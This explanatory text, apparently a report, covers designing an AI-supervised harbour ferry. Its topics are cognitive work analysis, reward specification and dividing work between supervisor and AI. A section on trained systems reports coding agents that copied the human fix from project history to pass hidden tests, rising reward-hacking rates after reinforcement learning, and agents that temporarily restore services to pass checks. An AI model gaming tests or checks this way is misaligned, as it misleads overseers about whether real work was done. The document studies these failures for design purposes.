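Suppose the sensors detect a kayak at 250 m, 240 m ahead along the ferry's track and 70 m to one side. The ferry will reach the point where their paths cross in 240 ÷ 2.5 = 96 seconds. The kayak, heading straight for the track at 0.7 m/s, will get there in 100 seconds, so it will be less than 3 m from the track when the ferry arrives. To stop short of the crossing point, the ferry must start braking within (240 − 25) ÷ 2.5 = 86 seconds.

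| Step | What it involves here | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Something small has appeared 250 m away | AI |
| Observe | Measure its position, speed and heading | AI |
| Identify the situation | It is a kayak, and it will reach the ferry's track at almost the same time as the ferry | AI; the supervisor checks the camera |
| Predict the consequences | Work out what happens if the ferry holds its speed, slows or stops, and whether the paddler has seen it | AI calculates the tracks; the supervisor judges the paddler |
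| Weigh the goals | Put safe distance ahead of the timetable, and avoid stopping in front of a ship | Supervisor |
| Define the task | Let the kayak pass ahead | Supervisor |
| Plan the procedure | Slow to 1.25 m/s and speed up once the kayak is clear | AI |
| Act | Adjust the thrusters | AI |

If the ferry starts to slow 30 seconds after detecting the kayak, it has covered 75 m by then. Slowing takes another 10 seconds and about 19 m, and the remaining 146 m take 117 seconds at the lower speed. The ferry reaches the crossing point 157 seconds after detection, nearly a minute behind the kayak.

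In this division the supervisor joins near the top of the ladder without having done the earlier steps. The display therefore has to show the AI's conclusions and its confidence in them, or the supervisor will have to work through those steps while the 86 seconds run down. The kayak's estimated speed matters most, because at 1.4 m/s the kayak would cross after 50 seconds, with the ferry still 115 m away, and nobody would need to act.

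People who know a job well often skip steps. *Advanced modelling for team collaborative decision making analysis* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a helmsman who carries out a steering order without weighing any options. The ferry's AI needs a shortcut too. If a swimmer surfaces 30 m ahead, it has (30 − 25) ÷ 2.5 = 2 seconds before it must brake, so it has to go directly from noticing the swimmer to stopping, and no supervisor can take part in the decision.

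The table shows only one possible division of the work. Naikar drew the ladder for an uninhabited surveillance aircraft as a set of questions, such as whether anything threatened the aircraft and whether its route should change. Naikar then shaded the ladder in two ways, each showing a different division of the work between two actors.

### More than one person and one machine

Most models of how people work with automation assume one person, one machine and one task. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), Naikar and colleagues argue that these models fail in work such as emergency management, where several teams and many machines deal with changing conditions. They criticise lists of what people and machines each do better, and the ten-level scale of automation. Both encourage designers to assign a task to either a person or a machine, although the best choice may depend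 on what each can see or reach at the time.

Many levels of the scale also assume that a machine can propose good options for a person to choose, approve or veto. Naikar and colleagues cite a study of military transport planning in which the machine's options were usually obsolete because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When planners could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range than they might have alone. A veto also requires someone who can judge the proposal, and Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake.

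Naikar and colleagues want designers to support work in which people and machines play parts that no one could have assigned beforehand. They illustrate this with an invented ambulance journey. A program finds the fastest route, but a dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour. The driver reaches the blockage, sees a way round it through a golf course and takes that instead. The program then plans a new route from there.

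Naikar and colleagues expect work with AI to become more collaborative and less supervisory as a result. This fits disaster response better than a four-minute ferry crossing on a fixed route, where a supervisor can usually judge whether slowing down is sensible. But even the ferry involves more than one person and one machine. A second supervisor may be free to help, and an attendant on the quay may have a better view of the kayaker than anyone in the control room.

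### The diagram of work organisation possibilities

Rasmussen and Vicente recognised that teams reorganise themselves as conditions change. Naikar and Elix object that the standard fourth phase still describes arrangements that people already use or that seem reasonable in familiar situations, such as how a surgeon and an anaesthetist divide the work of an operation. This leaves out arrangements that appear only in a crisis. For example, researchers found that US Navy aircraft carriers had a strict formal hierarchy, but that during complex operations lower-ranking staff made critical decisions without waiting for approval.

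Naikar and Elix therefore added the diagram of work organisation possibilities. For each piece of work, analysts rule out the actors who could never do it, whatever the situation, and the diagram shows who is left. They apply six criteria:

- compliance with policies and regulations;
- safety and reliability;
- access to information and controls;
- coordination;
- competencies;
- workload.

Coordination and workload seldom rule anyone out permanently, since people will accept a heavy load for a while if they have to.

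The method's developers applied it to a future maritime surveillance aircraft for the Royal Australian Air Force. Regulations reserved the captain's authority for the flying crew, so only they could arm weapons. Only people at the four stations with windows could sight targets by eye. With one person at each station, any one of the four could do this work or any combination could share it, which gave 15 possible arrangements.

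The same reasoning applies to a small part of the ferry service. Suppose the actors are the ferry's AI, two shore supervisors and a quay attendant.

- The AI and both supervisors can slow or stop the ferry, but the attendant has no controls. Three actors give 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities.
- Both supervisors and the attendant can judge whether a paddler has seen the ferry. The AI has not shown that it can do this reliably, so there are again 7 possibilities.
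- An invented harbour rule requires a licensed person to authorise a restart after an emergency stop. Only the supervisors have licences, which gives 2² − 1 = 3 possibilities.

Together these make 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 ways to organise three pieces of work. The team does not need to examine each one, but it has to make sure the design allows them all. If the attendant is to help judge what paddlers are doing, the attendant needs a quick way to reach the supervisors. If the second supervisor might have to stop the first supervisor's ferry, both need its controls and the training to use them. Naikar and Elix want the designers of teams, interfaces, training and automation to work from the same diagram. Otherwise the staffing plan may rely on the second supervisor even though that person's screen does not show the ferry.

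If possibilities are kept open, two people may both act, or each may wait for the other. Tao and colleagues warn that unclear responsibilities make teams less efficient, and they call for a clear division between crews on board and on shore. Designers can keep possibilities open and still divide responsibility clearly if they treat the diagram as a record of who can do the work and add a rule for who is responsible at any given moment. Supervisors with 86 seconds to act need that rule in advance, because they don't have time to discuss who should respond to the kayak.

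### Recent studies of autonomous and low-crewed ships

Tao and colleagues used the first two phases to study teams that operate autonomous ships. They built an abstraction hierarchy from published research, trial material and expert interviews, and broke the tasks down further with hierarchical task analysis. They then joined the decision ladders of different team members into a "decision wheel", which shows how information passes between the members.

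Finally, the researchers turned the wheel into a network and removed tasks from it to see which ones the others depended on. They started with the tasks that most often lay on the shortest path between two others. The network's connectivity fell sharply once 16.7% of the tasks had been removed, and the network barely functioned after 54.2% had been removed. A design team could use this calculation to decide which tasks need a backup. But the percentages come from a model built partly on expert opinion, so they are not failure rates for real crews.

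They left out the three later phases as less relevant to their focus on tasks and decisions. This saved effort, but the fourth phase is meant to examine how work is divided, in this case between ship and shore.

The Royal Netherlands Navy faces a similar question with ships that carry very few people. *Method for Designing Operational Management Concepts for Low-Crewed Surface Vessels* (2025) combines cognitive work analysis with design thinking to create and evaluate operational management concepts for these ships. Each concept specifies which functions people and machines carry out, and where.

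The navy is also comparing such concepts in simulators at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. In *Crewed–Uncrewed Teaming*, Van den Oever and Heeman (2026) describe this work as preparation for a fleet in which crewed and uncrewed systems operate together. One concept places staff on a frigate's bridge, in a separate room, on deck and ashore, while a leaner one has two operators on the bridge and two on deck.

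### Comparison with the other methods

Hierarchical task analysis is the most familiar alternative. Analysts break a goal into subgoals and tasks, and add plans that specify when to do each one. In the team version that Tao and colleagues used, analysts also record who acts and through what medium, and experts test the result with "what if" questions. The effort ratings in the table are rough judgements.

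| | Hierarchical task analysis | Core-task analysis | Cognitive work analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A defined goal, procedures, and experts' accounts of the task | Observation, recordings and interviews with people at work | Technical documents, interviews and, where possible, observation |
| Output | A tree of tasks, with plans for their order | Nine core-task functions and the habits of the people who perform them | Up to five linked models of constraints |
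| Effort | Moderate; rises with the level of detail | High, because of the fieldwork | Very high for all five phases; much less for the first two |
| What it tends to miss | Situations with no planned sequence, and work that nobody has listed | Demands that arise only with the new technology | Habits and informal roles that analysts have not observed; the exact order and timing of tasks |

The methods have different weaknesses, so a team can usefully combine them. The ferry team could use core-task analysis to discover that skippers wave to kayakers, and an abstraction hierarchy to work out what purpose the wave serves. Hierarchical task analysis would suit docking, where the steps have a fixed order and a missed step matters.

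### Objections to cognitive work analysis

The most practical objection is the effort required. Naikar accepts that the method is hard to learn and hard to do well, and that this has held back its use. The work also grows quickly when analysts study a whole organisation instead of one person and one machine. Naikar and colleagues reply that analysts may not need so much detail. After extensive analyses for military aircraft teams, they felt that the final design had depended more on a high-level understanding of the work, though they cannot be sure, since the detailed analysis may have given them that understanding. When resources are limited, Naikar and Elix allow analysts to derive the diagram of work organisation possibilities from work domain analysis alone.

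Another objection is that two analysts may produce different models of the same system. One might treat keeping the channel clear as a purpose of the ferry service and another as a priority one level down, so their chains of why and how would differ. Naikar found that even the basic terms are ambiguous. In Vicente's glossary, "system" can mean the whole organisation, the work domain, a worker or a piece of automation. Naikar defined the terms more strictly and wrote guidelines for the first phase, but admitted that the later phases needed much more work. Clearer terms should reduce disagreement, but they do not show how often trained analysts agree. As with the core-task grid, a design team can have two people model the system separately and compare the results.

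Turning the model into a finished design is harder. A hierarchy can show that the supervisor needs to know the kayak's speed, but the team still has to decide how to display it. The best evidence that the models help comes from ecological interface design, which uses them to create displays. Naikar's review found that, in experiments, such displays generally improved performance on complex or unusual tasks without worsening performance on routine ones.

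The evidence for other uses is weaker. Naikar and colleagues used the method to design the crew structure for an airborne early warning aircraft that did not yet exist. The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design, military experts preferred it to the alternatives they had considered, and the defence department changed the aircraft's specifications to suit it before signing the contract. This shows that the analysis was useful to the buyers, but nobody tested whether the crew performed better, because there was no aircraft or simulator to test it in. Naikar points out that even a later success might be due more to the aircraft's displays than to its crew structure.

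Naikar and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated the use of cognitive work analysis for designing human-AI systems that reorganise themselves, and that more research is needed on how to represent the properties of "intelligent" machines. The diagram of work organisation possibilities depends on knowing what each actor can do. Whether an actor has a licence or a window is easy to check, but what an AI can recognise may change with the light or with a software update. The ferry team would have to record the conditions under which the AI has shown that it can do each piece of work, and recheck them after every update.

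## Specifying the goals and limits of the AI

An abstraction hierarchy records that the ferry has to keep a safe distance and keep to its timetable, but not how many seconds of delay are acceptable for a wider pass. A skipper decides this on each crossing, but an AI has to be given the answer in advance, in a form it can calculate with. The design team therefore has to write a specification that sets out the AI's objectives, the measures of its performance, and the constraints it may not break.

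How the team specifies the goals depends on the kind of AI. A planner calculates the cost of several possible tracks and chooses the one with the lowest cost, so the team can put the costs directly into it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and after each one a rule called the reward function gives it a number, the reward. Training changes the system so that it collects more reward over a whole crossing. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts a hazard analysis method to such systems, notes that the reward function implicitly defines all the objectives, including safety.

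### From purposes to measures

The team can base its first draft of the goals and limits on the hierarchy. Purposes become objectives, priorities become measures and trade-offs, and the needs of other people in the harbour become constraints. The entries below are invented, as are all the ferry's numbers.

| In the analysis | In the specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose: carry passengers safely and on time | Objective: reach the far quay without touching any craft, person or structure |
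| Priority: keep to the timetable | Measure: seconds late on arrival, each with a cost |
| Priority: keep a safe distance from other craft | Measure: closest distance to any small craft, with a cost or a fixed limit |
| Priority: keep the channel clear for ships | Constraint: do not enter the ship lane unless the ferry can leave it before the next ship arrives |
| Equipment: what the sensors and brakes can do | Constraint: never go too fast to stop within the distance the sensors can see |

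*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a similar method for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. The designer lists everything the system should do, asks why each item matters, and repeats the question until reaching objectives that matter for their own sake. For a car, the reason to avoid traffic is to minimise time. Asking why in this way moves the designer up an abstraction hierarchy. If the ferry team's list includes "hold the marked track", asking why might show that the track keeps the ferry out of shallow water and makes its path predictable to other craft. The team should specify those two objectives rather than the track itself, because a penalty for leaving the track would make the ferry less likely to swing wide of a kayak.

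Mistakes of this kind are common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of only its results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

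Many objectives have no direct measure, so Shi and Knox replace them with measurable stand-ins, which are hard to choose well. For "minimise collisions" they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (a sudden change in acceleration), but a car would then score badly for braking hard to miss a child and barely lose points for slowly scraping along a parked van. When a system could exploit a stand-in, they advise using several, chosen so that the system can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted.

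The team may then have too many measures. A late departure and a slow crossing both cause a late arrival, so penalizing all three would count the same minutes twice. Shi and Knox draw the measures as a diagram of causes and effects and look for the cheapest set that covers the measures that matter. A measure is covered if the set includes it or covers all its causes. The ferry team could measure late arrival alone, or late departure and slow crossing together. The second choice is safe only if the diagram is complete. If a blocked quay also delays arrivals, for example, the two measures would not include that delay.

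### Prices and fixed limits

Suppose the ferry's planner has two ways past a kayak. Plan A passes 15 m ahead of it with no delay, and plan B passes at 60 m with a delay of 40 seconds. If the specification sets a penalty of 1 for each second of delay and 20 for a pass closer than 30 m, plan A's penalty is 20 and plan B's is 40. The planner therefore follows its specification by picking A, though the skippers would probably be appalled by that choice.

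The obvious correction is to raise the penalty for a close pass. Shi and Knox would find the right penalty by asking people to compare made-up outcomes. If harbour staff would rather lose 40 seconds than pass at 15 m, the penalty must be above 40 seconds. If they would accept the close pass to save 120 seconds, it must be below 120. Each further question about the midpoint halves the range, so four more leave a range of five seconds. With several measures, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations of weights. The method never asks about a range it has already excluded, so the answers cannot contradict one another, but one careless answer can also rule out the right penalty for good. Shi and Knox present the theory and have not yet tried the method on people.

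No penalty fully solves the problem. With a penalty of 80, the planner still passes at 15 m whenever the wider track would add more than 80 seconds. The penalty is also the same for passing at 1 m as at 29 m unless it increases as the distance shrinks.

With a fixed limit of 30 m, the ferry must choose plan B however long the delay. The limit also leaves a 5 m margin over the ferry's stopping distance of 25 m from full speed. In crowded water, though, the ferry may have no permitted move. If kayaks come down the channel in a line, 40 m apart, the ferry cannot pass between them because it needs a gap of at least 60 m. If it stops and a kayak drifts to within 30 m, the ferry is breaking the limit, and moving away from that kayak may bring it too close to another.

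The specification has to say what happens then. One possible order is:

1. Slow down and wait for a gap before entering the ship lane.
2. If no gap opens, stop. A kayak that approaches a stopped ferry does not put the ferry in breach.
3. If the ferry is in the way of a ship, leave the lane at no more than 0.5 m/s, showing lights and sounding the horn, and keep at least 10 m from every kayak.
4. If that is impossible too, stay stopped and call the supervisor, who should preferably know about the problem already.

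At 0.5 m/s the ferry can stop within 1 m in 4 seconds, so the third rule can allow a smaller distance. But it needs 200 seconds to travel 100 m at that speed, so the rule works only if information about the ship reaches the ferry early enough. The team could instead vary the limit with speed, for example by setting it to the stopping distance plus 5 m. The limit would then be 30 m at full speed and 11.25 m at half speed, leaving the planner more room. Paddlers may still dislike a ferry passing 11 m away, even if it can stop in time.

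Knox and colleagues propose checking such numbers before any training by comparing three outcomes: a successful trip, a crash, and never setting off. Suppose the ferry's reward function gives 1,000 for a completed crossing, minus 100,000 for a collision and 0 for staying at the quay. A hundred completed crossings and one collision add up to zero, so running the service scores higher than staying at the quay as long as fewer than one crossing in 101 ends in a collision. The penalty would have to be about a billion to keep the ferry at the quay unless fewer than one crossing in a million ends in a collision.

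They could apply this test to nine published reward functions for driving. Seven gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. Under the strictest function, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The results show that specialists can publish a reward function without working out which outcomes it scores higher. They don't show how companies set up the cars they put on the road, because the functions came from research projects, one of them about a racing video game.

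Some developers would object that a system facing such a large penalty will learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the system improves, or beginning training with a system that already drives fairly well.

### Checking the goals against other people's

A specification can be consistent and still put the AI's goals in conflict with those of others who use the same water. To prevent this, Karvonen and colleagues recommend task analysis, such as core-task analysis or cognitive work analysis, but they do not give a procedure. The ferry team could ask who else each of its goals affects and record what the specification should include as a result.

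| Who | What they need | How a ferry goal could conflict with it | What the specification could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayakers | To know early what the ferry will do | To save time, the ferry changes course at the last moment | Change course early and by enough for a paddler to see |
| A cargo ship's pilot | A clear channel, because the ship cannot stop quickly | To keep its distance from a kayak, the ferry stops in the lane | Do not wait in the lane when a ship is due |
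| Standing passengers | A steady ride | To avoid other craft, the ferry turns sharply | Limit the rate of turn except to prevent a collision |
| People living by the harbour | Quiet nights | To warn other craft, the ferry sounds its horn | Use the horn only for craft on a converging course |
| Another ferry in the service | Room to dock | Each ferry gives way to the other and both wait | State which one goes first |

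Some of these conflicts disappear once someone notices them. Others remain. For example, a ferry between a kayak and an approaching ship may not be able to give both enough room. The team then has to rank the goals, and the harbour authority should take part, since a programmer has no special right to decide who waits. The ranking may also need to vary by location. Knox and colleagues note that driving culture and people's preferences differ between regions, so a single reward function may not suit every region.

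The table can include only people whom somebody has thought of, which is another reason to start with fieldwork.

### How far researchers have taken this route

Few if any researchers have used a core-task analysis or a cognitive work analysis to set the objective of a working AI and then tested the result. Studies that use these methods usually end with advice about interfaces. Burns, Bryant and Chalmers (2005), in *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models*, analysed command and control on a Canadian frigate. They built 38 submodels, in which they treated values as soft constraints, similar to the costs in a planner, and used the models to derive 132 information requirements for an interface. More recently, *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) used cognitive work analysis to study how children use voice assistants and chatbots and where these systems could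 improve, but it did not try to write the systems' objectives.

The closest examples come from software engineering. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) breaks a goal into a tree of subgoals, attaches a sensor measurement to each of the lowest subgoals, gives every branch a weight, and compiles the tree into a reward function. The main example is a small rover that learns to park. Its four subgoals have weights of 1, 3, 1 and 0.5, and avoiding collisions, with a weight of 3, accounts for about 55% of the total weight. A developer can change a priority in the diagram without editing code and trace each part of the reward function back to a goal.

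That traceability also lets a reader find what looks like a mistake in the example. The rover minimises its score. Its radar and laser sensor each produce a penalty between 0 and 1 that rises as an object gets nearer. The formula multiplies the laser's penalty by 0.3, because fog can degrade that sensor, and then uses the smaller of the two penalties. Suppose the radar detects an object very close by, for a penalty of 0.9, while the laser detects nothing near, for a penalty of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The formula uses 0.03, so the rover is barely penalised for being close to an object that its more trusted sensor has detected. Using the larger penalty would avoid this.

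Chan and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Leung, Shen and colleagues, proposes a related method in which designers map the subgoals that a system needs so that it does not develop unwanted behaviour. Both methods start from what the designers know and do not include watching people do the job, so a ferry team would have to connect fieldwork to the goal tree on its own.

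### What a trained system learns

A planner that adds up costs follows its specification as far as its sensors and predictions allow. A trained system's behaviour is less closely tied to its specification, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, whether or not the designers intended it.

**Side effects** can follow when designers leave something out of a reward function, because the AI is then trained as if it didn't matter. If designers forget that noise bothers the harbour's residents, and the horn makes kayaks move aside, the AI may learn to sound it throughout every crossing. Designers could penalise any impact on the surroundings, but Knox and colleagues warn that this has some of the same problems as rewarding a style of driving. It would also penalise even the small disturbance to other craft that a ferry has to cause when it crosses.

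**Reward hacking** can start from a rule that looks sensible. Suppose the ferry earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards the quay and loses nothing for moving away. It can repeatedly reverse 10 m and approach again, earning 10 points each time without ever docking. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the system is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function. To look for such loopholes, they suggest taking a recorded trip with the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two versions' scores. If the bad trip scores higher, the fault is probably in the reward function.

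Developers often train software agents by giving them a description of a fault in a program and rewarding them if their repair passes a set of hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that passing the tests only approximates a correct repair. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that some agents looked up the answer. On a task involving Django, a widely used web framework, one model searched the project's stored history, found the human programmers' repair, and then changed its own copy of the function. Other models copied working code from leftover folders. *Maco-RL*'s developers removed the history and the spare copies, and prevented agents from altering the test files.

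Such behaviour may become more common with reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of an association, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it only suggestive. The survey's wording seems fairer because the comparison covers only one family of models.

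A hack may be hard for a supervisor to notice because the result can look like success. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer services, counts cases in which an agent deliberately restores a service temporarily, instead of making a lasting repair, to pass the checks. Someone watching the service would see it recover and might learn of the underlying fault only when the service failed again.

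A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. If every kayak in the simulator is orange, avoiding kayaks and avoiding orange objects earn the same reward. The difference appears only when the ferry meets a grey kayak. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Rewriting the reward function would not fix it, because the function was already correct. The team has to train the ferry in more varied scenarios and test it in conditions where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

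*RL-STPA* describes another check, in which developers train a system on one combined reward and then evaluate it on separate parts of that reward. This could show that a ferry with an excellent total keeps perfect time but passes too close to kayaks. For the most important limits, the team can also add a separate program that blocks any command that would break them. Enforcing the 30 m limit then no longer depends on what the AI has learned, although it still depends on the sensors detecting the kayak.

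### Where the system ends

These objectives apply only to the part of the work that the team has included in "the system". Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, argue that designers often define the system more narrowly than the task. The people left outside the system then have work that nobody has planned for.

Frizell and Weir begin with cars. Cruise control manages speed without help, but controlling speed is of little use without the rest of driving, so somebody still has to drive. A more capable car may control everything under certain conditions. It looks autonomous on the stretch of road it can handle, but the whole journey also includes places where it must hand back control. Frizell and Weir consider level 3 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation especially troublesome, because the car is in control while the driver has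 to watch it. SAE International, which publishes the scale, requires the level 3 driver only to respond when the car asks, but the driver may still have to take control at short notice.

Their hypothetical naval example is a team leader with several operators, each responsible for one part of the job. The navy automates two of these roles and asks one person to monitor both. If designers consider each automated role separately, they may record two fully autonomous systems and miss the monitoring job they have created, for which they may not have provided training or displays. Frizell and Weir say such a job is harder to spot in a more complicated team, but they offer no data on how often designers miss one. The Helsinki metro studies found much the same thing in real work, where drivers had roles beyond driving the train.

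Suppose the ferry spends four minutes crossing and six minutes at the quay. If the team defines the AI's task as steering from quay to quay, the AI does the whole task without help, and the team can call the ferry autonomous in the specification. But the crossing is only 40% of the ten-minute cycle. Somebody still has to check that the ramp is clear, stop boarding when the ferry is full, help a passenger whose wheelchair is stuck, and wipe salt off the cameras. During the crossing, somebody has to notice if a passenger falls overboard, which the AI may not detect if its sensors only point outwards to detect other craft.

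If the team defines the task as "carry passengers across the harbour", all this work falls inside the boundary. Frizell and Weir concede that the choice is partly subjective, since every system belongs to a larger one. A team that kept widening the boundary would end up analysing the whole city. A practical rule is to trace each input and output of the AI until it reaches a person who has the time, training and equipment to deal with it. Clean cameras are an input, so the team must name who cleans them. A ferry stopped in mid-channel is an output, and if the only person who can tow it goes home at 10 p.m., the service needs a later shift or an earlier last crossing.

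## Dividing the work between the supervisor and the AI

Once the design team has settled what the system includes, it has to decide who does each task. Human factors researchers call this function allocation. On the ferry, the supervisor and the AI could divide the tasks of watching for small craft, predicting their movements, choosing a way past them and controlling the thrusters.

The simplest policy is to automate everything that engineers know how to automate. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes this as a popular strategy, but it leaves people with whatever designers found too hard or too expensive to automate, as Bainbridge warned. A company could instead give each function to the supervisor or the AI, whichever costs less, but it would need an accurate model of the costs. The ferry company would struggle to estimate the cost of a bored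 supervisor failing to notice one kayak in five years, though it can easily estimate the wages it would save.

### Lists and levels of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. In such lists, people are typically better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed and tireless repetition. The designer gives each function to whichever does it better, but Naikar and colleagues object that the best choice may change with the circumstances. The ferry's radar works better than a supervisor's eyes in fog, but among waves it may lose a kayak that the supervisor can see on camera.

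A list also assigns each function entirely to one party. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying undersea robots, described levels at which a person and a computer could share a decision. The table gives the ten-level version in Hornbæk and colleagues, applied to a ferry with a kayak ahead.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the supervisor decides everything |
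| 2 | Shows every possible way past the kayak |
| 3 | Shows a few of them |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the supervisor vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the supervisor |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the supervisor only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the supervisor only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the supervisor |

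In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added four stages that correspond to steps in human thinking: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. The ferry's AI might detect and track kayaks without help, predict their paths, wait for approval before choosing a manoeuvre (level 5), and then control the thrusters itself. Designers choose among these combinations mainly by their effect on human performance, and then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

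### Objections to levels

Designers can predict that effect only if they have data on how people perform at each level. In 1985, the researcher Harold Price judged that allocation methods needed large amounts of data, calibrated to each new design, and that these data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning quote him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and consider his judgement still true.

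A single level of automation also describes a mixture of functions poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines whose policies defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. With experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately. They changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. In 2014 a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger asked a workshop on automated drilling whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. That response is weak evidence, but the airlines reached their conclusion after using the levels in service.

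Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, point out that on the scale, automation communicates less as it becomes more autonomous, although autonomy and communication are separate choices. For example, a ferry that brakes for a swimmer without asking can still alert the supervisor immediately. Older models also tended to assume one automated system at one level, whereas operators now work with several systems that may not exchange information.

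Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation when they worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. A ferry team faces the same choices if separate programs handle docking, collision avoidance and the timetable.

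*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the concept of stages and levels of automation and argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would address some doubts about its use in design. The levels give a team a quick way to state who has final authority over a particular decision, but they are much less informative when used to label a whole ferry.

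### Analysing how each party depends on the other

Coactive design, developed by the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and colleagues, starts from the interdependence between people and machines. For each piece of work, designers ask who could do it, who could help, and what they would need from each other. The answers become design requirements. Each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it where necessary.

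The diagram of work organisation possibilities shows who could do a piece of work. This analysis adds what one party would need in order to help another do it. The entries below are invented.

| Work | Who could do it | Who could help | What the help requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a kayak | AI | Supervisor, when spray confuses the radar | The AI marks areas where its detection is poor |
| Judge whether the paddler has seen the ferry | Supervisor | AI, by pointing the camera | The supervisor can tell the AI which kayak to follow |
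| Choose a way past | Either | The other party | The supervisor sees the planned track before the ferry turns |
| Stop for a swimmer 30 m ahead | AI | Nobody, because only 2 seconds remain | None before the stop; the AI reports it afterwards |

Dividing the work by a list of strengths would assign detection to the AI and might leave out the task of marking areas where detection is poor. But the table can't show when help has to arrive or how responsibility shifts during an event.

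### The Joint Control Framework

Lundberg and Johansson designed the Joint Control Framework to describe such changes over time. Analysts first map the processes under way and who controls them. For example, an air traffic controller with two aircraft to land has two processes that need the same runway. Analysts then work out at which of six levels of control people and machines perceive, decide and act. These levels, which run from purposes down to movements, describe what a decision is about, not how much a machine does.

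| Level | What it concerns | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | The canoe club is holding a race |
| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Get the passengers across safely |
| 4. Values | Priorities and trade-offs | Put safe distance ahead of the timetable |
| 3. Generic | Plans that suit many situations | Let crossing craft pass ahead |
| 2. Implementations | The plan fitted to this situation | Slow down now for this kayak |
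| 1. Physical | Objects and movements | The kayak's position; the ferry's speed |

Finally, the analysts draw a chart called the Score, which has six parallel timelines, one for each level. They mark the points on these timelines where somebody receives information, makes a decision or acts.

Lundberg and Johansson charted a landing clearance from an air traffic control tower simulator. The controller read the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar (level 1) and recognised that it was ready to land (level 6). The controller then checked the wind against the landing plan (level 3), scanned the runway to see if it was clear (level 2), and gave permission to land. Nearly all the information arrived at level 1, so the controller had to work out its wider meaning.

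Their other example was a prototype for managing drone traffic over a city. The display showed congestion as a heat map, and the operator could set a limit on congestion directly, so the information, the decision and the control were all at level 4. The automation then decided which drones could take off. An operator who doubted those decisions could inspect and overrule them drone by drone, which moved the work down to level 1.

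A mismatch between levels creates work. People have to infer the overall situation from details when there is little automation, while a lot of automation shows them the overall situation but may leave them not knowing which details produced it. An operator who decides at one level but has to act at a lower one must also work out which small adjustments will have the intended effect.

In the ferry example from the decision ladder, a kayak 240 m ahead is due to reach the ferry's track after 100 seconds. The supervisor decides to let it pass ahead of the ferry, which is a plan at level 3. If the supervisor can give that instruction directly, the AI slows the ferry to 1.25 m/s from the 30th second, and the ferry reaches the crossing point after 157 seconds. By then the kayak, moving at 0.7 m/s, is about 40 m beyond the track.

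Now suppose the only control is a speed lever, at level 1, and the supervisor guesses that 2 m/s is slow enough. Slowing takes 4 seconds and 9 m, and the remaining 156 m take 78 seconds. The ferry arrives after 30 + 4 + 78 = 112 seconds, when the kayak is only 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 m past the track. The supervisor made the right decision, but using the lever required a calculation that the AI could have done better.

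Lundberg and Johansson had not applied the framework in a completed design cycle or measured how much effort it takes compared with other methods. They expect analysts to need software for long episodes or several simultaneous processes. A team could still apply the framework by hand to the few events that worry it most.

### What happens when the automation does more

Neither framework predicts how well people will perform. Researchers have studied this mostly by comparing degrees of automation, where a higher degree means a higher level, automation of later stages, or both. In the lumberjack effect, more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle. The main evidence for this effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which covered 18 experiments.

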